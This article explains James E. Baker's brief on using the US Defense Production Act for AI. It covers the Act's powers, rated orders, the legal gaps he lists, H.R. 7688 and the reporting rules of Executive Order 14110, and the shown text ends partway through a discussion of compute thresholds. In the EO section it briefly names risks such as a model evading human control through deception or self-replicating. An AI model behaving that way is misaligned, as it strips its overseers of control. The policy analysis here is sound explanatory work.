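# James E. Baker's "A DPA for the 21st Century": the Defense Production Act and Artificial Intelligence

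## What is the report, and what did it say the Defense Production Act could do for AI?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is the main US law that lets a president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense. In April 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published James E. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a brief on what the law could do for artificial intelligence (AI). Baker argues that the Act already covers AI, that the government could use the Act's milder powers more right away, and that Congress should settle what the stronger powers mean before a crisis forces it to.

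Baker is a national security lawyer. He was legal adviser to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, and later a judge and then chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. He had also been a State Department attorney, a Senate aide and a Marine infantry officer, according to the author's note to *From Shortages to Stockpiles*, his 2020 article on the Act and COVID-19. When the CSET brief appeared, he was a professor at Syracuse University and had just written *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2021), a book on national security law and AI.

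Baker thinks several existing laws already give the government some power over AI, and that commentators overstate the difficulty when they call it ungovernable because so many companies and universities work on it, many of them in secret. He argues for using the Act because AI development depends on hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity. A law that can secure an adequate supply of those inputs and give national security users priority access to them is therefore an AI law, even if its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. The argument is strongest for chips and electricity, which suppliers deliver to order much as steel mills deliver steel. It is weaker for talent, because the Act's power to put government orders first excludes employment contracts, so no president can use it to conscript engineers.

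### A Korean War statute

Congress gave the executive branch sweeping control over industry in the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Much of that control lapsed after 1945, and when war broke out in Korea in June 1950 the Truman administration wanted it back, as Neenan and Nicastro recount in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report. The law that Congress passed that September had seven titles. Besides steering defense production, the president could requisition property, fix wages and prices, ration consumer goods, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, and three survive:

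- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders (the priorities authority) and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities (the allocation authority).
- Title III supplies money: loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments that build up domestic production.
- Title VII holds the definitions and a mixed bag of other powers. They include obtaining information from companies (section 705), shielding approved agreements among competitors from antitrust claims (section 708), bringing outside experts into government (section 710) and reviewing foreign investment (section 721).

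All of this depends on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has broadened considerably. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now includes energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The definition does not mention AI, but Baker treats AI as clearly covered, and his position is strong for systems that the military or the intelligence agencies buy. A commercial model with no government customer would have to qualify through critical infrastructure or some "directly related activity", and Baker expects companies to challenge such a broad reading in court.

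Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Baker describes a five-year cycle, but the intervals have varied. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 renewals by 2023, many of them short stopgaps, and the 2018 renewal ran for six years. Baker sees each renewal as a chance to rewrite the law with AI in mind.

### Who holds the powers, and how a rated order works

Presidents delegate most of this authority. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource: Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything else, including chips and servers. A secretary can use the power only for a program that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has determined in writing to be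 necessary or appropriate for national defense. As of January 2026, the list of approved programs in the Department of Commerce's *Schedule I to Part 700* (2026) included aircraft, ammunition and border security but had no entry for AI. An agency that wanted priority for AI hardware would have to fit it under a heading such as "electronic and communications equipment".

President Trump amended the order twice in 2026, both times for energy. The first amendment, dated March 13 and published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the energy secretary use section 101(c), a special power over energy supplies, independently, as the commerce secretary already could. The second, which the White House issued under the same title (2026) on September 8, extended section 101(c) and the general Title I powers over energy to the interior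 secretary. It also sends disputes between secretaries over energy to the National Energy Dominance Council, and to the National Security Council as well if they involve military operations or defense infrastructure. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, adopts the Energy Department's existing procedures. Neither amendment changes the commerce secretary's power over chips and other industrial goods.

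Title I is used day to day through rated orders, which are contracts or purchase orders that carry a government priority rating. The rating is either DO or DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of ordinary commercial work when the delivery date requires it. The rating also includes a program code, so an aircraft contract might be rated DO-A1. Under the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), a rated order must have the rating, a definite delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough), an authorized signature and a statement certifying its national defense use. The supplier must then place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority extends down the whole supply chain. A supplier has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, according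 to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system within Commerce.

Baker says that DX ratings need the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and a list of DX programs from the Department of Defense (2011) gives the same rule. He also says that DO ratings, the lower kind, need the approval of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, which is doubtful. The Commerce rules on assigning ratings give the Pentagon authority, as a "delegate agency", to rate orders for approved programs, and they do not mention an under secretary. The Pentagon also puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts, and Neenan and Nicastro describe the rating as a standard clause. Baker himself gives a figure of about 300,000 rated contracts a year, too many for an under secretary to approve one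 at a time. A Pentagon contract for computing could therefore carry a DO rating without any senior official making a decision about AI.

### Baker's proposals for AI

Baker would reserve the allocation authority for an emergency, such as a war or a rival country's AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive security advantage. In the meantime, he wants a public debate about that authority so that officials and companies know what to expect. He wants the government to start using the other powers now, or to use them more fully.

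Baker worried that companies were turning to chips designed for a single product, which could leave the government short of general-purpose ones. He suggested that the government could use Title I to reserve capacity for general-purpose chips and to get priority access to cloud computing, either routinely or in a crisis. The first idea is more limited than Baker allows because the priority rules have no force outside the United States, as the Bureau of Industry and Security makes clear. A rated order placed with an American chip designer would not bind a foundry in Taiwan that makes its chips. Baker cites the dependence on Taiwan and South Korea as a reason for Title III subsidies, but he does not consider how it affects rated orders. Title I is better suited to cloud computing, provided the data centers are in the United States.

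For electricity, Baker turns to section 101(c), the Title I power to "maximize domestic energy supplies". He cites the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, when the government used the Act to direct energy sales, and imagines it using the Act to direct power to server farms. The government must first make two findings, which Baker counts as three. The materials, services or facilities must be scarce, critical and essential for producing or conserving energy or for building energy facilities, and there must be no other reasonable way to get the result. These conditions fit an order for turbines or transformers better than an order to send existing power to one class of customer, which adds nothing to the supply. The general priorities authority in section 101(a), which also covers energy, looks like a sounder basis for redirecting existing power.

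Energy has since become a major use of the Act, though mostly through Title III funding and for purposes other than Baker's. Congress set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases in its July 2025 budget law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the spending to a gas pipeline into New York, a coal export terminal, up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $50 million for transmission lines serving Virginia and West Virginia. In October 2026 Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production endanger national defense, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). The administration has defended the projects by citing energy security and lower bills. New transmission lines may well help data centers along with other users, but nobody has acted on Baker's idea of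 reserving power for computing.

Baker's main target for Title III was extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. One Dutch company makes all the machines. Baker suggested that the government could help an American manufacturer get started and guarantee to buy a set number of its machines. The president must first personally determine that industry will not fill the gap in reasonable time and that Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical remedy. Projects to fix a single shortfall also need an act of Congress once they pass $50 million in total, unless the president waives the rule in an emergency. Few had passed that mark when Neenan and Nicastro wrote. The whole Title III fund received $53.6 million in 2019 and, after the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, about $1.5 billion in 2022. Creating a rival to the Dutch company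 from nothing would almost certainly cost more than a fund of that size could cover.

The other hardware gap Baker wanted Title III to fill was in chip foundries, but Congress subsidized new plants through a different law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Title III agreements that Neenan and Nicastro list for 2023 are for lithium, nickel, graphite, aluminum and cobalt, and range from $15 million to $90 million each. Baker's more modest suggestion, a guaranteed purchase of labeled data for particular military or intelligence uses, fits that scale much better. Labeled data consists of examples that people have tagged so that a model can learn from them.

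Baker's talent proposal relies on section 710, which lets the president employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability without compensation" and keep a reserve of private-sector executives trained for government posts. Baker was responding to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. He thought the government could use section 710 to borrow people who would never take a full-time government job at government pay. President Eisenhower set up the reserve in 1956, but it later fell into disuse. Baker concedes that the Obama administration's revival had little apparent effect, and no unit was active in 2023. He does not mention that, under Executive Order 13603, a unit can go to work only after the secretary of homeland security declares in writing that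 an emergency affecting national defense exists. The reserve is therefore poorly suited to an ongoing shortage, and the useful part of the section is the power to employ unpaid experts.

Foreign-investment review, by contrast, already applied to AI's supply chain when Baker wrote. Section 721 is the legal basis of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign acquisitions for national security risks. President Ford created the committee in 1975, Congress gave the president power to block deals in 1988, and a 2018 law extended its reach to more transactions involving critical technologies and sensitive personal data. The process allows 45 days for a review, normally up to 45 more for an investigation, and 15 for the president's decision. By Baker's count, presidents had blocked six deals outright since 1990, all with some Chinese connection and most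 in semiconductors or communications. He asks for little new law here, but he wants the committee's staff to include people who understand AI and who will examine who gains access to data and cloud computing as well as who buys hardware and software. CFIUS runs under its own executive order, and lawyers usually treat it as a separate regime, so it is weak evidence that the rest of the Act would work as smoothly.

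### The pandemic behind the brief

Much of the brief is adapted from an argument Baker made in 2020 about masks and ventilators. Eight of the twelve issues he wants Congress to settle appear under nearly the same headings in his article that year. The four he added for AI concern universities, talent, industry surveys and litigation. Baker wrote the 2020 article when COVID-19 had killed more than 116,000 Americans, and he complained that the government had been slow to use powers it plainly had, and had then used them "only in an episodic rather than systemic way".

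The brief contrasts Trump's and Biden's use of the Act. In Baker's telling, Trump made headlines in April 2020 by invoking it, ostensibly to compel companies to make medical equipment, and a second order authorized officials to use it to get respirator masks from 3M. By July, front-line workers were still short of masks, gowns and gloves. Later that year the administration used priority ratings eighteen times to channel raw materials to vaccines and treatments, but Baker thinks it never did so strategically or openly. As a candidate, Biden promised full use of the Act. Once in office, he used it to clear bottlenecks in vaccine components, help Merck produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and finance factories for tests and medical gloves. The preparation impressed Baker, because companies had heard for months that the orders were coming and officials worked out the needs with them. He wants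 the same for AI, with expectations set early enough that a president seldom has to compel anyone.

Baker was writing less than three months into Biden's term, and the contrast is probably too sharp. Cecire, in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (2025), points to scholars and practitioners who treat Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program that began under Trump, as a defining modern use of the Act. Cecire's own view is that recent use was inconsistent and unevenly coordinated. Baker and Cecire also differ on allocation. Baker believed that the executive branch had hardly used that authority since the Korean War and that Biden got results by rating contracts instead, while Cecire says the government used it in the pandemic to redirect protective equipment and medical devices. Neenan and Nicastro side with Baker, saying that no president has used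 it since the Cold War, but their source is a government report from June 2019, before the pandemic began. There may be slightly more precedent for allocation than Baker supposed.

### The safeguards

Baker points to six protections in response to critics who have long called the Act a "commandeering" law. Most of the Act's provisions expire unless renewed. Companies don't have to accept less than fair market value. Federal courts can hear disputes and issue injunctions. Only the president can make certain decisions. The interagency Defense Production Act Committee must report to Congress every year. Information that companies supply for industry surveys can be treated as confidential, and in practice the Commerce Department treats all of it that way.

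Some of these safeguards would protect an AI company better than others. The price rule, which bars a supplier from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, works tolerably when there is a market to compare with. For something made specially in an emergency, there may be no comparable order, and Baker admits that fair value then becomes unclear. A company could sue, but it would find little modern precedent on either side, because the leading cases outside CFIUS mostly date from the 1950s. The decisions reserved to the president are mainly those that release Title III money, while departments hold the power to rate orders. The annual report centers on Title I, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which chairs the committee, plays what Cecire calls a largely incidental part in coordinating the Act's use. The president can override confidentiality by deciding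 that withholding the information would harm national defense.

The Act's expiry date is the protection that most reliably brings Congress back to the subject, but it is incomplete. The foreign-investment, antitrust and liability provisions are permanent, and the power to demand information lasts two years longer than the other temporary provisions. When the Act lapsed in October 1990, Congress did not renew it until the following August, and it backdated the renewal to the day of the lapse.

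## Which gaps in the Act did Baker identify, and has Congress closed them?

Baker thought the pandemic had exposed gaps in the Act that would matter again if the government ever needed AI in a hurry. He listed twelve issues for policymakers to settle in consultation with industry and universities. Congress has extended the Act several times since then without settling any of them, although a House bill would deal with some. The issues are:

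1. New contracts: can the government make a company accept one, even for something it does not normally supply?
2. Universities: do the Act's powers reach them?
3. Talent: how can the government hire AI specialists at government pay?
4. Surveys: how far can the government inquire into AI companies?
5. Allocation: what are the limits of this very broad power?
6. Liability: when does the Act protect a company that obeys an order?
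7. Other laws: can an order under the Act override them?
8. Voluntary agreements: can companies realistically use section 708?
9. Procurement: do the government's buying rules drive suppliers away?
10. Pricing: what is a fair price in an emergency?
11. Transparency: how much should the government report about its use of the Act?
12. Litigation: which disputes will end up in court?

Issues 1, 4 and 5 concern how far the government can compel a company, and all three have since come up in disputes over AI models.

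### Universities and talent

The Act's powers apply to any "person", which section 702 defines as an individual, a corporation, a partnership, an association or any other organized group. That seems to include universities. The Commerce Department's rules make this less clear, because its survey rules name academic institutions and its rules for rated orders do not. Baker thinks the statute's definition is decisive, and he is probably right about what Congress allowed. But agencies have to follow their own regulations, so an official who sent a university a rated order before Commerce amended the rule might lose in court.

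Baker imagines a rival country making a sudden AI breakthrough. The U.S. government wants immediate help from university labs but ends up in litigation over academic freedom instead. He also suggests using Title I to prioritize academic programs that train AI specialists, which would make the academic freedom question even harder. He recommends clear regulations and a debate in Congress before any emergency, covering universities generally and not just the research centers that the government already funds.

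The main obstacle to recruiting talent is pay. Section 703 lets agency heads hire outside the competitive civil service and the normal pay scale, but only up to a cap, which Baker put at $207,000 in 2019. A new computer science PhD, he says, could make as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company. He suggests signing bonuses and incentive pay, which the military and the Public Health Service already offer. He also wants the government to make more use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets people work for it temporarily while their employers keep paying them, and he wants Congress to relax the limit on their numbers. That would help recruit professors, since the law covers universities, research centers and some nonprofits. Baker expects it to bring in people from industry too, but the law does not cover for-profit companies.

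### Liability

A company that puts a government order first may have to break contracts with other customers. Section 707 protects it from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker reads this as covering breach of contract but not torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. He argues that the section does not mention torts and that courts expect clear words before they displace state law.

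The wording may be broader than Baker allows, since "damages" could easily include compensation for an injury. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to reimburse them for settling with veterans. The government argued that section 707 protects companies only against customers whose orders they have displaced. The Supreme Court held that the section gives immunity but no right to reimbursement, and it did not decide how far the immunity extends.

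The gap matters most when the government asks for something new, as it might with an AI system for military use. Baker points to the law that protects makers of pandemic countermeasures. The law seemed clear, but some companies apparently stayed out of the market until Congress expressly said that it covered respirators. He takes no position on whether AI companies deserve protection, and he doubts that one rule could fit every use of AI. He wants Congress to identify in advance where companies are likely to ask for protection.

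### Overriding other laws

When Trump invoked the Act in April 2020 to keep meatpacking plants open, he raised the question of whether the Act can override health and safety rules. Congress normally writes "notwithstanding any other law" when it wants a statute to override others. Baker thinks the government could argue that an emergency power does so even without that phrase. He asks Congress to decide which AI emergencies, if any, would justify an exception, and to write any exceptions into the Act.

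The government's argument looks weak because Congress wrote overrides into other parts of the Act but put none in the general priorities and allocation powers. Section 101(c), the energy power, applies notwithstanding other provisions of the Act, and Title III frees the government's own purchases from some limits in existing law.

Copyright is a hard example. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. In 2025 Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, proposed invoking the Act against such suits, which has some appeal if damages could cripple a company that the military depends on. But section 707 protects only what a company does to comply with an order, and the companies copied the disputed works before any order existed. It also covers only damages and penalties, so courts could still issue injunctions.

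An order to train a new model for the military would give a company a better defense. But federal law already lets a copyright owner sue the government for compensation when a contractor infringes with the government's authorization. A judge would probably hesitate to read the Act as taking that compensation away when Congress never said so.

### Voluntary agreements

Companies that coordinate production or divide up customers normally risk an antitrust case. Section 708 lets them do so under a government-approved agreement, with the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission watching for harm to competition. Baker thinks the section is so convoluted that it deters use, and he found no apparent record of such an agreement before COVID-19.

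Baker overlooked at least two voluntary agreements made under section 708. Under the Maritime Administration's Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which the government approved in 1997, shipping companies agree to provide the Pentagon with vessels and other capacity in stages as a crisis grows. The Voluntary Tanker Agreement is a similar arrangement for fuel. Both are closer to what Baker wants for AI than the pandemic agreement he discusses, because the companies make their commitments in peacetime. Cloud providers could pledge computing capacity in much the same way.

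The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored the pandemic agreement in August 2020. It let companies jointly plan the manufacture and distribution of protective equipment, vaccines and other supplies, but only for activities that FEMA had approved. The attorney general first had to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The law also calls for public meetings unless companies would have to reveal trade secrets or confidential information, and when Baker wrote, FEMA had used that exemption for every meeting. He thinks an AI breakthrough might require a similar effort, and he wants Congress to study beforehand how section 708 works in practice.

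In June 2026, Trump cleared the Pentagon to begin its own consultations with companies about an agreement under Section 708. The section first requires a finding like the one he made in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Protection from antitrust suits comes only with an approved agreement or plan, not with the finding itself. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) links the move to the war with Iran, which had strained stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles.

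### Procurement, prices and reporting

Baker includes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, though he concedes it is not strictly part of the Act, because he thinks the Pentagon uses priority ratings so often partly to make up for slow contracting. A rating moves an order up the supplier's queue but doesn't reduce the paperwork that comes before the order. Baker argues that small AI companies may stay away because selling to the government is too much trouble, and not only because of objections on principle like those some Google employees raised to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. He would simplify the process, perhaps using AI to find the delays, and he offers the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as a model because its deadlines are set in days. The executive branch began rewriting the regulation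 in 2025, without any change to the Act.

Baker worries that the government could press a company to accept less than the market price, and that a sole supplier could overcharge in an emergency. He wants Congress to codify the Pentagon's long practice of negotiating contracts under the Act. He gives no AI example, but a leading model modified for the government is an obvious one, because the existing price rule depends on a comparable order, which may not exist.

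To increase transparency, Baker proposed that agencies report faster and in more detail during emergencies, including on specific contracts and incentives. He also wanted hearings on why the government did or did not use the Act against COVID-19 shortages, so that officials would learn the lessons before an AI emergency.

### What companies could argue in court

Baker expects at least six kinds of challenge. A company or university could argue that the government has:

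- gone beyond "national defense"
- failed to follow the statute or its regulations
- violated the First Amendment
- violated the Fourth Amendment
- violated the Fifth Amendment
- relied on a power that has lapsed through disuse

Baker does not rank these arguments. The best one will often be that the government failed to follow the rules, because a judge can rule on a missing finding or a defective order without second-guessing the president on security. The national defense argument is harder to win because the term is defined broadly and judges usually defer on such questions, but it gets stronger the further a product is from any government use.

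A First Amendment claim depends on what the government orders a company to do. Renting out computing time is not speech, but writing new code or changing a model's answers might be. Apple argued that writing code is speech when the FBI tried to force it to help unlock an iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, which left the question open.

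The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches but probably would not stop an ordinary industry survey. A demand for a company's model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, would be more contentious. Under the Fifth Amendment, a company could claim that the government took its property without just compensation. That claim would be weak if the company got the market price for a rated order, but stronger if the government diverted its products or exposed its trade secrets without paying.

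Disuse is the weakest argument against relying on the Act's powers. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court let the city prosecute a restaurant under an anti-discrimination law from the 1870s, holding that a failure to enforce a law does not repeal it. Congress has also kept renewing the Defense Production Act, which makes it hard to argue that any of its powers has lapsed.

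Baker would rather have Congress settle these questions than the courts. Litigation causes delay and may expose companies' trade secrets and AI milestones in the press. He also thinks governments tend to overreach in a crisis and neglect the long-term consequences. Legislation brings in more points of view and lets companies know what to expect. He notes that the country took almost two decades to find something like a balance between security and privacy under two surveillance laws, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. His preference for Congress is in some tension with his view that it is better to test the law's reach now than in an emergency, since companies usually test a law by suing.

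Baker sets four criteria for a new Act, of which only the first is specific enough to check a bill against. The Act should settle the twelve issues. It should also apply the lessons of COVID-19, establish expectations among AI developers as well as traditional defense companies, and use modern language, so that officials do not hesitate to use the law and companies and universities do not hesitate to respond.

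### Extensions since 2025

The Act's temporary powers expired on September 30, 2025. The law that ended the 42-day government shutdown on November 12 extended the Act through January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). Congress then extended it again, to September 30, 2026. In late 2025, Congress also added title VIII, which restricts some American investments in sensitive foreign technology but addresses none of the issues Baker raised.

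The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law. Its text on the Act only moves the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), so as of December 5 the temporary powers had six days left. The House passed the stopgap by 370 votes to 48 (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and Trump signed it on September 2 (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026).

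The annual defense authorization bill could carry a longer renewal, as it did in 2018, but the fiscal 2027 version has met opposition in both chambers. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure to the bill before sending it to the Senate. The Senate version, S. 4784, was still a bill in November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee cited it in *Defense, 2027*.

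### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is the most serious attempt to rewrite the law. Three Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. It would extend the temporary powers to September 30, 2031. As of August 13, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

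| Baker's issue | What H.R. 7688 would do |
|---|---|
| 1. New contracts | Leaves the disputed wording alone, but limits Title I orders to those "necessary" for national defense, not "necessary or appropriate" |
| 2. Universities | Keeps the definition of "person", but requires new regulations within 360 days |
| 3. Talent | Updates the pay cap, removes a $50-a-day limit on consultants' pay, and requires executive reserve units in three departments |
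| 4. Surveys | Limits them to "necessary" information, bars demands for sensitive personal data, and raises the top fine from $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 5. Allocation | Allows control of the general civilian market only in a declared emergency, for one year plus up to 180 days |
| 6. Liability | Renumbers section 707 and changes nothing else |
| 7. Other laws | Lets the president waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up procurement of critical technologies and minerals, and some permits |
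| 8. Voluntary agreements | Drops a ten-day minimum from the consultation process and cuts the requirements for the government's rules on agreements |
| 9. Procurement | Adds the waiver under issue 7, a preference for off-the-shelf software and a website for suppliers |
| 10. Pricing | Sets no test of a fair price for a rated order |
| 11. Transparency | Requires yearly agency reports listing every priority rating, a searchable public record of awards, and testimony to Congress |
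| 12. Litigation | Sends every civil challenge to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC |

The bill does most to improve transparency, but the new reports would be annual, and Baker wanted faster reporting during an emergency. A proposed database would allow updates in real time, but only for members of the Defense Production Act Committee.

The bill puts the emergency requirement for allocation in section 101(b), which concerns control of the general civilian market, so the Pentagon could still issue ordinary rated orders without a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition on all of Title I.

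The waiver power would resolve part of issue 7. It covers regulations but not statutes, so it would be harder for a president to claim that the Act overrides copyright or safety legislation. But the bill does not define "relevant", as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a president could argue about which regulations qualify. Sending lawsuits to one court would produce a nationwide ruling sooner, though appeals courts are poorly equipped to hear evidence about what a company can build.

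The bill mentions AI once, in a list of fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology must consider when deciding what to study. It would also make the national security adviser the committee's nonvoting chair and the White House budget director its executive director. Baker had suggested giving the National Security Council a larger role in Title III decisions, and the bill moves in that direction.

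### Narrow the Act or modernize it?

In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. He says presidents of both parties have used an increasingly broad definition of national defense to subsidize the industries they favor. The money involved has grown. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone.

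Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a former deputy national security adviser, is among those who want to modernize the Act. Supporters of a strong Act see it as central to building the industrial capacity that national security requires. H.R. 7688 mostly follows that approach. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and raise the limit on what the Title III fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. It would also end the requirement that Congress pass a law to approve larger purchases. In return, Grabow's side would get some limits, including a 15 percent ceiling on government shareholdings and a ban on Title III aid to companies in which the president's immediate family has a large stake.

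This argument is mainly about subsidies, but most of the gaps Baker identifies concern compulsion and legal risk. Without spending more on Title III, Congress could specify whether a company must accept an unfamiliar contract, whether universities count as "persons", and who pays when an emergency product injures someone. Skeptics could support clear limits on these points as easily as modernizers could, but the House bill leaves all three unresolved.

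## Could the Act make AI developers report on their models, as the 2023 executive order required?

The government could probably use the Act to require these reports, as long as it ties its questions to national defense. Section 705 gives the president broad power to demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act to make developers report on their most capable AI models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Trump later asked developers for voluntary access to their models.

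### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Act. He can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of whether US industry can support national defense.

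If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but prison would be a serious penalty for its executives. Anyone who willfully leaks confidential answers faces the same penalties. The president must also issue regulations requiring officials, before an inquiry begins, to define its scope and purpose and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

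The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses section 705 mainly for industrial base assessments, which study particular industries through mandatory surveys. The surveys cover topics such as research, suppliers, customers and finances. Baker lists past studies of rare earth elements, the C-17 transport plane and underwater acoustics.

The Commerce Department studied AI once, in 1994. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* described AI as strategically important to the military and most valuable for automating expert knowledge. According to Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*, the United States led in nearly every area but was quickly losing ground because of slow commercialization and falling federal funding. The assessment was a conventional use of section 705, a single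 report on the health of an industry that did not examine whether a particular product was dangerous.

Baker also cites President George H. W. Bush's warning that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. The warning was narrower than Baker implies. In his *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) objected to using subpoenas and search warrants to fill a new government database on industry. He told agencies to rely on voluntary responses for that data unless the president specifically approved compulsion, and he left section 705 available for other programs. He did dislike such powers generally, and five days earlier he had made a similar objection to a data-collection provision in a defense bill (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). But Congress expressly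 authorized industry studies eleven years later, so his objection now has little legal weight.

### What Baker wanted from it

Baker thought section 705 could become as important for AI as the power to prioritize contracts or review foreign investment. The government could use it to collect information about AI research and to forecast milestones and breakthroughs. He expected controversy, especially if officials extended its use from defense contractors to commercial AI and social media companies, many of which had never worked with the Pentagon.

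Baker wanted policymakers to debate whether the government needs more safeguards and limits when it collects information from private companies. He also wanted them to debate how far, if at all, it should use section 705 to look into companies doing AI research, and to have both debates before a crisis. He suggested cybersecurity standards for the collected information as one safeguard, given how often hackers had broken into government systems.

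Using its surveys to forecast breakthroughs would be a departure for BIS. In its instructions to companies, BIS describes any forecasts they give as speculative and for "aggregate, statistical purposes". A survey can establish how much computing power a company has and what it plans to train, but is much less likely to reveal what the resulting model will be able to do, which the company itself may not know.

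### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report, "on an ongoing basis":

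- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Until the government wrote testing standards, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

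The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order set temporary thresholds for both groups. The general one for models was 10^26 operations of computing during training. A standard estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. About two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the model. Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

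6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below it. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical top speed, would take two weeks to do the larger training run. It would take longer in practice.

The general threshold was high for its time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 318 times fewer than the threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. A Biden official reportedly said the aim was to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models just below the threshold, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of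 Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also criticized computing thresholds. They are easy to check before training begins, but they measure how much computation went into a model rather than what it can do.

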